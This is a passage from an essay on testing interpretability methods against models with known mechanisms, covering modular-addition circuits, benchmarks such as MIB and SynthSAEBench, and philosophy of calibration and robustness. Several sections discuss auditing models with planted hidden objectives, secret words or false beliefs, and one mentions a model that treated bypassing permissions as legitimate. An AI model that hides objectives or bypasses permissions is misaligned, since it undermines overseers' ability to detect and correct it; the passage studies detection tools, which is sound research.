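A second experiment shows how the choice of map can change a conclusion. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of vectors are alike, meaning that either both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, the variables seemed to be present in the early layers but were much harder to find in the third. This difference disappeared with flexible maps.

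The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the name-completion maps on names that were not used in training, accuracy was low. For one algorithm in the vector task, even the flexible maps stayed around 50%, apparently because they were not flexible enough. Testing maps on new kinds of input is therefore a useful safeguard.

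Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In a model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task, as it should in a sensible test. But even linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. They know of no principled way to choose a map in other cases.

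In some testbeds, the builder chooses where the model represents each variable. Tracr labels the dimensions that hold each variable, and strict training assigns each variable to a component. If a method needs a more complicated map than this to find a variable, it has missed where the builder put it.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *The Clock and the Pizza* that training can produce different algorithms from the same data. They trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Clocks use the same arithmetic with 12 in place of 59, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

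Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on circles, like the hours on a clock face. Zhong and colleagues described two ways to add such numbers.

The Clock algorithm adds numbers by adding angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is 30° past a full turn, the position of 1. Adding angles this way requires multiplying coordinates, which attention can do.

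The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the clock face. All pairs with the same total, such as 10 and 3, 11 and 2, or 9 and 4, have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can compute the total from the line, using only averages and absolute values. The weakness is that opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines meet. For example, 1 and 7, which total 8, have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, which total 10.

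This weakness gives the two algorithms different scores for a candidate answer *c*:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *a* and *b* are the inputs and *w* sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Only the Pizza score for the correct answer depends on the distance between *a* and *b*.

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention always weights both input numbers equally. When they kept only one circle in the equal-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network was right 33% of the time with one circle and 91% with three, so it was combining several imperfect copies of the algorithm. The researchers also measured how little the correct answer's score depended on the distance between the inputs, on a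 scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean less dependence. The result was 0.17 for the equal-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one, as expected if the first runs Pizza and the second runs Clock.

They then trained many networks with attention settings between these extremes. Networks tended to learn Pizza when attention was weak and Clock when it was strong, and the switch to Clock required stronger attention in wider networks. All the networks they compared got every test question right. Only about a third of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy used circles. Someone who trained a network on this task and took the Clock algorithm as the ground truth could therefore mark a correct interpretability method as wrong.

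#### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe the two as different circuits for the same abstract algorithm, which is based on the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem shows how several partial clues can identify a number. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In their account, each group of neurons in the network narrows the answer down to a set of similar candidates, and the output layer picks the number that best fits all the groups.

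*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), by most of the same researchers, examined a Clock model and a Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had released. They studied all the neurons that shared a frequency as a group, rather than one at a time. In both models, the inputs to these neurons formed a flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Averaging two points on a circle produces a disc, while adding their angles would produce a circle. The neurons in the Clock model also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, a dependence on distance that Zhong and colleagues had considered typical of Pizza.

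Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two architectures differed only slightly, though statistically significantly, in where their neurons responded most strongly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

The two released networks still differ in some respect, since the distance measure gave 0.17 for one and 0.85 for the other. Whether they count as running different algorithms depends on the level of description. Nobody wrote the networks' programs, so there is no specification to settle the question. A more direct test would be to build one network that certainly runs Clock and another that certainly runs Pizza, and check which measures tell them apart.

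### Different circuits for one task

Researchers who study language models usually compare circuits instead of algorithms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that two circuits can look different but compute the same thing. In their task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence, answering "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They built the sequences from words in four frequency bands, plus a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

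The circuits differed a lot. In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, where overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Repeated runs on fresh sequences from the same band had an overlap of only 0.39, so most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency and isn't evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

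Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. Across the five models, the added edges improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% of the amount they improved it in their own. In the four larger models, swapping activations between bands produced the source input's answer at least 94% of the time. They conclude that the circuits are different samples of the same mechanism.

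However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the size of the rare-word circuits, which are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. So two circuits can belong to the same mechanism without capturing it equally well.

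Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a known-answer test to check whether their tests could have missed a real difference between mechanisms. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt determines whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. Before looking for circuits, they used ablation to confirm in six networks that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. Circuits for the two routes had an overlap of only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same route. Edges specific to one route did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms when the mechanisms use different kinds of component. Mechanisms that share heads and layers would be harder to separate, and the researchers did not look for differences inside components.

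Judged by overlap alone, different tasks can also seem to share a mechanism, and a single task can seem to have two. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used EAP-IG and relevance patching to extract circuits for six tasks in five language models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

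Ablation results explain part of this. For EAP-IG circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. These circuits consist largely of MLP layers that many tasks need. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks but varied greatly between examples.

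### Scoring an equivalent answer

When a method's answer differs from the ground truth, the scorer has to decide whether the difference matters. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The two XOR programs are not equivalent by this definition, because each of the two-unit networks implements only one of them.

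Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva developed an approximate test that compares two networks without first interpreting either.

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the task.
2. Check whether the activations of one network's variants are closer to each other than to those of the other network. "Closer" means that a linear transformation can more accurately turn one set of activations into the other.
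3. If the variants are always closer to their own kind, the score is 0. If this happens only half the time, the score is 1, and the networks probably share an interpretation.

They tried the test on networks built from known programs for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six such programs in RASP, four based on sorting and two on counting, and used Gupta and colleagues' training method to make 100 networks from each. Pairs of networks that shared a program scored high. Pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs from a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01. The scores therefore reflected similarity between strategies as well as exact matches.

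On name completion, pairs of models from the same family (GPT-2 or Pythia) had high similarity scores, while cross-family pairs averaged 0.13. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. Two of the cross-family pairs scored higher than expected, and nobody has established why. The test also relies on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues question, because it uses linear transformations to measure similarity.

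A known-answer test can often settle equivalence more directly, by comparing what the two answers predict at the level the builder fixed. Suppose a network runs Program 1, and three methods return different answers:

| Returned answer | Input–output rule | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| (A or B) and (not A or not B) | Correct | Correct, because its variables always equal P and Q |
| (A or B) and not T, where T = (A and B) | Correct | Correct, because T is Q with 0 and 1 exchanged |
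| (A and not B) or (B and not A) | Correct | Wrong, because swaps give different results |

A scorer would reject all three answers if they compared the formulas as text, but accept all three if they checked only outputs. If the network had learned XOR only from examples, as a Pando model learns its decision tree, the third answer would also deserve full marks, because the builder would not know which program the network runs.

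Circuits are harder to score in this way, because the predictions drawn from a list of edges depend on the kind of ablation. Edge-by-edge scoring can also penalise a method for finding a redundant route that the network uses. But accepting any circuit with the right outputs is too lenient. It would be fairer to report the match with the built-in circuit separately from the results of interventions, and to examine the network whenever the two disagree.

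Building a model with a chosen mechanism avoids much of this trouble because the builder knows the correct answer, but other answers can still pass the same tests. In Lžičař's compiled programs, hundreds of random directions did as well as the correct ones at the final output. The `frac_prevs` model also keeps its whole input in the residual stream, so a flexible enough map could probably match it to a program that nobody compiled. Researchers should therefore decide which maps and interventions to allow before they run the method, or they may choose the ones that make the method's answer look right.

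## From success on a testbed to trust on an unknown model

Nobody needs an interpretability method to find out how a compiled transformer works, since its builder already has the program. Researchers score methods on testbeds because they want to know whether to believe the same methods about other models. That step relies on an argument from calibration:

1. The method reliably recovers known mechanisms in the testbed.
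2. The unknown model resembles the testbed in everything that the method's success depends on.
3. So the method's answer about the unknown model deserves trust.

A known-answer test can show that a method works on models like the testbed, but not that a new model is like the testbed, which often matters more. Suppose a method is right 95% of the time on models that resemble the testbed and 50% of the time on models that don't, and a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that a new model resembles it. The researcher should expect the method to be right 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77% of the time. Raising the method's testbed score to 99% would increase this only to 79%. A more realistic testbed, with an 80% chance of resembling the new model, would increase it to 86%.

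Even if both premises hold, the conclusion depends on how many models have the property being tested for. Suppose an audit detects 90% of hidden objectives and raises a false alarm on 10% of models that have none. If half the models in a testbed have a hidden objective, 90% of the alarms are correct, but if only one in a hundred unknown models has one, about 8% of the alarms are correct. AuditBench's success rates come only from models with a planted behaviour, so they don't measure how often audits raise false alarms on ordinary models.

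### Calibration in the philosophy of experiment

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking asked why anyone should believe what a microscope shows of things too small to see without one. Part of his answer concerns the tiny metal grids that microscopists use to find their place on a specimen. A technician draws a grid, labels its squares with letters, shrinks the drawing photographically and deposits metal in the same pattern. The result is too small to read with the naked eye, but under the microscope the technician sees the same lettered squares and knows they are really there because he or she made them.

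The grid is a testbed for the microscope, and trusting the microscope's picture of a cell still requires the second premise. Microscopists often have to stain a cell or treat it with chemicals first, which can create structures that were not there before. A metal grid needs no such treatment, so it can't reveal this kind of error. (Hacking also relied on the agreement of different kinds of microscope, which is a separate argument.)

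Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of physics, described calibration as checking an instrument with a surrogate signal, one whose correct reading experimenters already know. Someone with a new spectrometer might first test it on hydrogen, whose spectral lines are well known. If the lines appear in the wrong places, they have no reason to believe the instrument's readings for an unknown substance.

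Sometimes the surrogate closely resembles the real target. In 1964 physicists found that long-lived neutral kaons, a type of particle, occasionally decay into two pions. They checked their apparatus using short-lived kaons, which they already knew decayed that way. Since both decays produce the same particles, an apparatus that measured one correctly would probably measure the other correctly.

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that calibration can't settle whether an instrument works when scientists disagree about what it should detect. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with large aluminium bars, which were supposed to vibrate slightly as a wave passed. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Physicists had to know whether there were waves to detect before they could tell which detectors worked,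 but they needed a working detector to find that out. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

Weber's critics calibrated the bars by sending pulses of known energy into them, and their analysis of the recordings detected these pulses much better than Weber's did. Weber replied that real gravitational waves might produce signals of a different shape, which the critics' analysis could miss. Collins concluded that calibration works only if people already accept that the surrogate signal and the unknown signal affect the instrument in nearly the same way.

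Franklin replied in a 1994 paper that physicists had other good reasons to reject Weber's result. Some critics tried Weber's analysis on their own data and still found no waves. Weber's group had also made a programming error, and had reported simultaneous signals from two laboratories whose recordings were four hours apart because of a time-zone mix-up. Franklin thought the case was unusual, because experimenters can normally find a surrogate that resembles what they are looking for.

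Interpretability researchers are more like Weber than like someone testing a spectrometer. They don't know what the mechanisms of a language model look like, so they can't be sure that a planted circuit is a good surrogate for them. But Franklin's reply applies here too, because researchers can discover that a method is wrong without knowing the right answer. For instance, it might find features in a network with random weights that are as convincing as those it finds in a trained one.

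### Realistic training or a certain answer

In an online exchange, one of InterpBench's developers argued that known-answer tests make the problem more manageable because researchers would only have to build a sufficiently realistic testbed, instead of ruling out every possible source of error in a method. Another researcher replied that builders can't be sure a realistically trained network learned the algorithm they intended, and that if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training or the algorithm may not be realistic.

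Existing testbeds with more ordinary weights offer less certainty about the mechanism. Casper trained a small transformer in the ordinary way on labels from a secret rule, and it mostly memorised examples instead of learning the rule. Tracr guarantees the algorithm but produces weights that are mostly zero. Gupta and colleagues' strict training falls between the two, with more ordinary weights than Tracr's but some doubt about the circuit.

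The researcher who raised the dilemma still supported this kind of testing and did not consider the problem unsolvable. The researcher objected to treating a testbed like a benchmark of AI capabilities, such as the exam questions in MMLU, where developers can simply try to raise the score. A method might score higher on InterpBench only because it has adapted to the peculiarities of strict training, so researchers still need the usual controls and independent checks.

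A testbed has to resemble the unknown model only in the properties that affect the method, which makes the dilemma less severe. Researchers can find some of these properties by changing one at a time in a testbed. They can then measure some, such as the size of the gradients, in any model without knowing its mechanism. Others are harder to check. For example, nobody can measure how many features a language model has, or how they are correlated, without first solving the problem that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to solve.

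### When failure on an easy case counts

Builders of simplified testbeds often claim only that a method that fails on an easy case will also fail on a hard one. Gupta and colleagues argue that methods that can't find accurate circuits in InterpBench won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test because every feature in it is a single direction, which matches the assumption behind SAEs. Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument about the tools that did not help on Pando.

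This argument from failure requires only that the testbed be at least as easy as the unknown model in every respect that matters to the method. The two need not resemble each other closely. If the testbed is harder in even one of those respects, the method may fail on it and still work on the unknown model.

Pando's rules are simple and its inputs are clearly labelled, but in one respect it can be harder to interpret than a real model. Its SAEs were trained before the fine-tuning, so they have no latents made for features that the fine-tuning added. An auditor who trains an SAE on the finished model avoids this difficulty, even if the model is far more complicated. InterpBench may also be harder for gradient-based methods than a language model would be, because its gradients are unusually small.

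Features may also be harder to separate in SynthSAEBench than in a language model. Its SAEs have a quarter as many latents as there are features, which makes each latent more likely to mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the artificial features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If the real number is much lower, a language model's features may be easier to separate than the artificial ones. The limitations they list include "unknown unknowns", meaning properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include.

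As with compiled transformers, a failure is more informative when researchers know its cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso traced Matching Pursuit's poor recovery to the overlap between features, which gives reason to expect similar problems wherever features overlap. The SAEs' failure on Pando needs a further test with SAEs trained on the fine-tuned models. If those also failed, the argument against SAEs would be much stronger.

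### Patterns that also appear in language models

One way to test the second premise is to see whether methods behave the same way on a testbed as on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns that researchers had already seen in SAEs trained on language models and that also appeared in SynthSAEBench:

- Matryoshka SAEs capture concepts well but reconstruct activations poorly.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs do the opposite.
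- SAE latents detect concepts less accurately than simple classifiers trained with labels.
- Allowing more latents to be active raises recall and lowers precision.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs perform about equally well.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that results on SynthSAEBench transfer to language models. The match on all five patterns is evidence that the artificial features share something important with real ones, since a poor imitation would be unlikely to reproduce them all. But successful predictions would be stronger evidence, because researchers already knew all five patterns, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed the testbed to be large enough to produce realistic training behaviour.

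The match for Matryoshka SAEs is the least certain, because there are doubts about SAEBench's scores and because Matryoshka SAEs came last when Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the same artificial features.

### Circuit rankings on known and unknown models

*MIB* allows a more direct comparison because it tests many of the same circuit-finding methods on ordinary language models and on an InterpBench-style model with a known circuit. The ordinary models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Their tasks are name completion, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions, although not every model can do every task. The model with the known circuit does only name completion.

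For ordinary models, the benchmark uses each method to choose circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. It replaces the values on all other edges with values from a different input and calculates the circuit's faithfulness, *f*. This is 0 if the circuit does no better than an empty one and 1 if it matches the full model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far *f* is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes:

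CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

Here *C*ₖ is the circuit containing a share *k* of the edges. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0.5 when they contained less than half the edges and 1 otherwise, its CMD would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 (0 is perfect). For the model with the known circuit, the benchmark instead uses AUROC to measure how well each method separates true edges from others (1 is perfect).

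The table shows eight of the eleven entries that have results for all three models on name completion. Exact edge patching swaps each edge separately and measures the effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) and its integrated-gradients version (EAP-IG) estimate that effect. Uniform gradient sampling learns which edges it can remove. Information flow routes identifies components whose outputs resemble a later component's input, without intervening on the model.

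| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, values from other inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
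| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The rankings agree only partly. One version of EAP-IG does best on the known circuit and on Qwen, and almost best on GPT-2. Exact edge patching does best on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. Across all eleven entries, the rank correlation between published scores on the known-circuit model and those on GPT-2 is 0.12, compared with 0.69 for Qwen.

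The rankings on GPT-2 and Qwen have a correlation of only 0.60, so the testbed predicted the ranking on Qwen slightly better than GPT-2 did. The testbed's low correlation with GPT-2 therefore does not simply reflect a difference between artificial and ordinary models. Without exact edge patching, that correlation rises to about 0.5. All these figures are rough because they come from a few rounded scores, and several of the entries are versions of the same method.

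The benchmark also uses different measures for the two kinds of model, so a method's rank can change even if it works equally well on both. Geng and colleagues showed that a circuit can match a model's answers better than the circuit its builders put in it. A method could therefore have an excellent CMD and still find the wrong edges. Calculating CMD on the known-circuit model too would show whether the disagreement comes from the measures or the models.

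The benchmark's second part tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. To add 17 and 25, for example, a model might compute whether to carry a one. If researchers have found where the model stores that variable, they should be able to replace its value with the value from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, and change the answer from 42 to 32.

For Gemma on the easier science questions, one proposed variable was the position of the correct answer. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions from examples of what each swap should do, succeeded in 76% of swaps on average across layers. Selecting ordinary neurons succeeded in 63%, and selecting SAE features in 54%. Across the benchmark, SAE features were no better than neurons. This fits the finding on SynthSAEBench that SAEs miss information that methods trained with labels can extract. Nobody knows whether Gemma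 uses the proposed variables, so a low score may mean that the hypothesis is wrong. But all the methods were tested on the same hypotheses, so comparing them is still useful.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on this benchmark. Entries improved circuit finding by combining several methods and discarding components whose effects were unstable. Non-linear maps greatly improved variable finding, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a reason for caution about this result, because a flexible enough map can perform the computation it is supposed to find. The benchmark's private test set for name completion uses new names, which partly protects against this problem.

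### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers can test interpretability methods on full-sized language models by planting behaviours in them, but the planting can itself make the behaviour easier to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. They studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, some from earlier work and some they trained themselves. Some models had been trained to treat false facts as true, others to give bad advice or keep a word secret, and one to show a preference for cats.

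They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then converted these averages into words, which included "Culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking. Adding the average difference to a model's activations while it answered ordinary requests also made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the cat-loving model offered a "cozy cat coffee".

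Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. The agent identified at least the general subject for 91% of the models when it could ask them five questions, and for 82% when it could ask none. An agent without the results managed this for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by representing baking all the time. To test this, they removed the relevant direction from three fine-tuned models. All three then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two predicted ordinary text better. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no traces.

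A method that succeeds on such a model may therefore have detected the narrow training instead of the behaviour. This breaks the second premise, because a model that acquired the same behaviour during ordinary training might not have these traces. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding a tenth as much unrelated text weakened the traces considerably, and with an equal amount, the agent usually failed. But in some cases the model also learned the false facts less well.

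*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) ran a more controlled test on 61 models of about a billion parameters, each trained to have one of three traits: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. It used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that versions of the same model with the same trait showed it about equally often. The white-box tools still varied widely in how well they revealed the trait, so how strongly the models displayed it could not be the only cause.

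The most realistic method inserted the trait into the data for one stage of a model's ordinary training, and traits inserted this way were usually among the hardest to find. Traits were even harder to find after the researchers copied them by training fresh models on the outputs of models that already had them, using a different base model for each copy. Activation oracles identified the trait 16.3% of the time in these copies and 41.1% of the time in the models trained directly. The researchers suggest that a copy learns the trait from fairly natural text and so avoids the marks left by artificial training data.

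Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably help. In eight comparisons, it made activation oracles less accurate in two, made them more accurate in two, and did not change their accuracy in four. Some of the weakening that Minder and colleagues saw may have come from models learning the facts less well, which the later study controlled for. The two studies also used different tools and traits, so this may not be the whole explanation.

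A tool's success rate on planted behaviours depends partly on how the builders planted them. Testing the tool on several versions of the same behaviour, each planted differently, would show how much the planting method matters. Even the hardest version, though, may be easier to detect than a behaviour that nobody planted.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on ordinary models while still having a known answer to check them against. They looked for unexpected behaviours that the models already had, rather than planting them, and measured how changing the prompt affected those behaviours. This partly avoids the trade-off between realism and certainty, but the known answer covers only the effect of changing a prompt, not the mechanism inside the model.

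In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. Despite its parameter names, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11 when called with 10 and 2. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. The names evidently caused this mistake, since Gemma made it in only one of 30 replies when the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.

Their system, CHIVE, automates such investigations. It collects many replies to each prompt, with most prompts taken from real conversations, and an AI model searches the replies for odd behaviour. An AI agent then runs between 5 and 15 experiments, each of which changes the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs. Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency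 by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was no more than 15 points. The false claims were plausible, because the agent had chosen to test them.

Another AI agent judged each claim from the original conversation. In some conditions, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, SAEs, and natural-language autoencoders, which are models trained to describe activations in words. The agent could not change the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment.

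None of the tools improved the agent's predictions on either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. Replacing the main agent, Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

The tools did influence the agent. In the `randomNum` case, a natural-language autoencoder's output described Gemma as probably generating a number "between min and max", which helped the agent see the cause. But other outputs missed the cause or misled the agent, which cancelled out the gains. The outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the conversation, but rarely connected the two. For claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that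 the part of the prompt caused the behaviour only 0.6% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with earlier tests on fine-tuned models, where similar tools had helped. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, so no concept looks out of place. The readable traces that Minder and colleagues found fit this explanation.

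However, the comparison changes both the type of model and the task. Tests on fine-tuned models usually involve identifying a hidden trait, while CHIVE involves judging whether a particular edit would change a behaviour. The tools might be better at suggesting possible causes than at choosing between them. Running CHIVE's test on models with planted behaviours would show which difference matters. AuditBench's results for white-box tools were also mixed, so the tools were less successful on fine-tuned models than the comparison suggests.

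Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the ability to suggest causes is a strong defence of the tools. They examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped explain a model's behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. These cases show that the elicitation confounder affects this use of the tools too, though four are too few to show that the tools never suggest anything new.

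The result has practical consequences because Anthropic uses such tools in system cards, its published safety reports on new models. In these reports, Anthropic has claimed, for example, that a model saw bypassing permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out in their summary of the study that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed permissions without that belief, which is a claim about cause and effect. The behaviours in system cards are often more sophisticated than those in CHIVE and may be easier to recognise in the activations, so the tools could do better there. Nobody has shown that they do, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until experiments confirm them.

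## What agreement among methods adds

A known-answer test is informative only if the testbed resembles the model a researcher wants to understand, and this resemblance is hard to establish. Comparing methods avoids the problem, because the researcher can run several on the model itself and check whether they agree. Philosophers of science call a result robust if different methods all produce it. Comparing methods this way is also called triangulation.

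### The argument from coincidence

The best-known example is Jean Perrin's early twentieth-century argument for the existence of atoms, which used measurements of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, counts thirteen ways of determining this number. They drew on phenomena as different as radioactive decay, electrochemistry and the motion of tiny particles in water, and gave consistent answers. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, quote the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who wrote that such agreement "would be miraculous if matter were not composed of molecules and atoms".

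Biologists face a harder version of the problem, because they often work with models they know to be partly false. A complete model of an ecosystem would have too many quantities to measure, so every usable model leaves things out. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) proposed building several models that share one biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. If the models all give the same result, it probably comes from the shared assumption rather than from any one simplification.

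Levins's example was the prediction that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. One model had a few separate kinds of environment, another had a continuous range, and a third added simple genetics. All three supported the prediction.

Levins also described a case where agreement was misleading. Two models implied that a species with a higher natural growth rate has a smaller average population. Levins traced both results to an unintended property that the models shared. In each model, a higher growth rate also made an oversized population crash faster. Adding an outside predator to one of the models could reverse the result.

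*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) explains why agreement should help by comparing two ways of organising an argument. In a chain of *m* steps, each with a probability *p* of error, the chance that every step is right is (1 − *p*)ᵐ. Ten steps with a 5% chance of error each have only a 60% chance of all being right. If *m* separate arguments lead to the same conclusion, each with a probability *p* of failing, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them fail is *p*ᵐ. Three arguments that each fail 40% of the time will all fail only 6.4% of the time.

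Many interpretability findings depend on a chain of steps, each of which could go wrong. A researcher might train an SAE, label its latents, and then trace a circuit through them. A second way to reach the same finding would therefore be valuable. But Wimsatt warned that robustness is illusory when people wrongly assume their methods are independent.

### Methods that rule out rival explanations

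Schupbach argues that independence is the wrong requirement, because many convincing cases don't meet it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed pollen grains moving in water. He first suspected that the motion was unique to that plant, but then saw it in the pollen of other plants and later in powdered minerals. These experiments had nearly everything in common, so a fault in one could easily have affected the others.

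The tests were still useful together because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. The motion also occurred with pollen from other plants, so it was not peculiar to the first plant, and with minerals, so it did not require anything alive. After many more experiments, Perrin concluded that the motion came from inside the liquid, which fitted Einstein's theory that unseen molecules caused it.

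On Schupbach's account, agreement from a new method adds support for the favoured explanation when that explanation predicts the same result from the new method and a rival explanation that has not been ruled out predicts a different one. The methods can be alike in every other way.

Suppose an SAE latent seems to track legal language. A researcher gives that label a 40% chance of being right and a 60% chance of only reflecting the texts used as examples, as happened with the labels annotators gave to directions in BERT. The researcher could check the label in two ways.

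- The researcher trains another SAE on the same texts with a different random seed, which sets its starting values. Under either explanation, there is an 80% chance that a similar latent appears. Finding one leaves the probability at 40%.
- The researcher tests the label on a different collection of texts. It has an 80% chance of holding up if it is right, but only a 10% chance if it reflects the original examples. If it holds up, the probability rises to 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 84%.

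Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning extends beyond experiments. Dethier reports fairly broad agreement that suitably varied experiments confirm a hypothesis when their results match, and argues that the same is true of models. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account of Brown's experiments but not its extension to most models. Molecules in water can explain why a particle moves, but the success of a real vaccination campaign can't by itself explain why two simulations predict it, because one must also assume that both simulations are adequate for the question. Harris argues that Schupbach's account does not apply when the simulations make incompatible assumptions about the same system.

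Interpretability methods are like experiments in that they take measurements from the actual network. But SAEs and transcoders are also simplified models of parts of the network. When two such models agree, a researcher still needs some reason to think that each is adequate.

### Objections to relying on agreement

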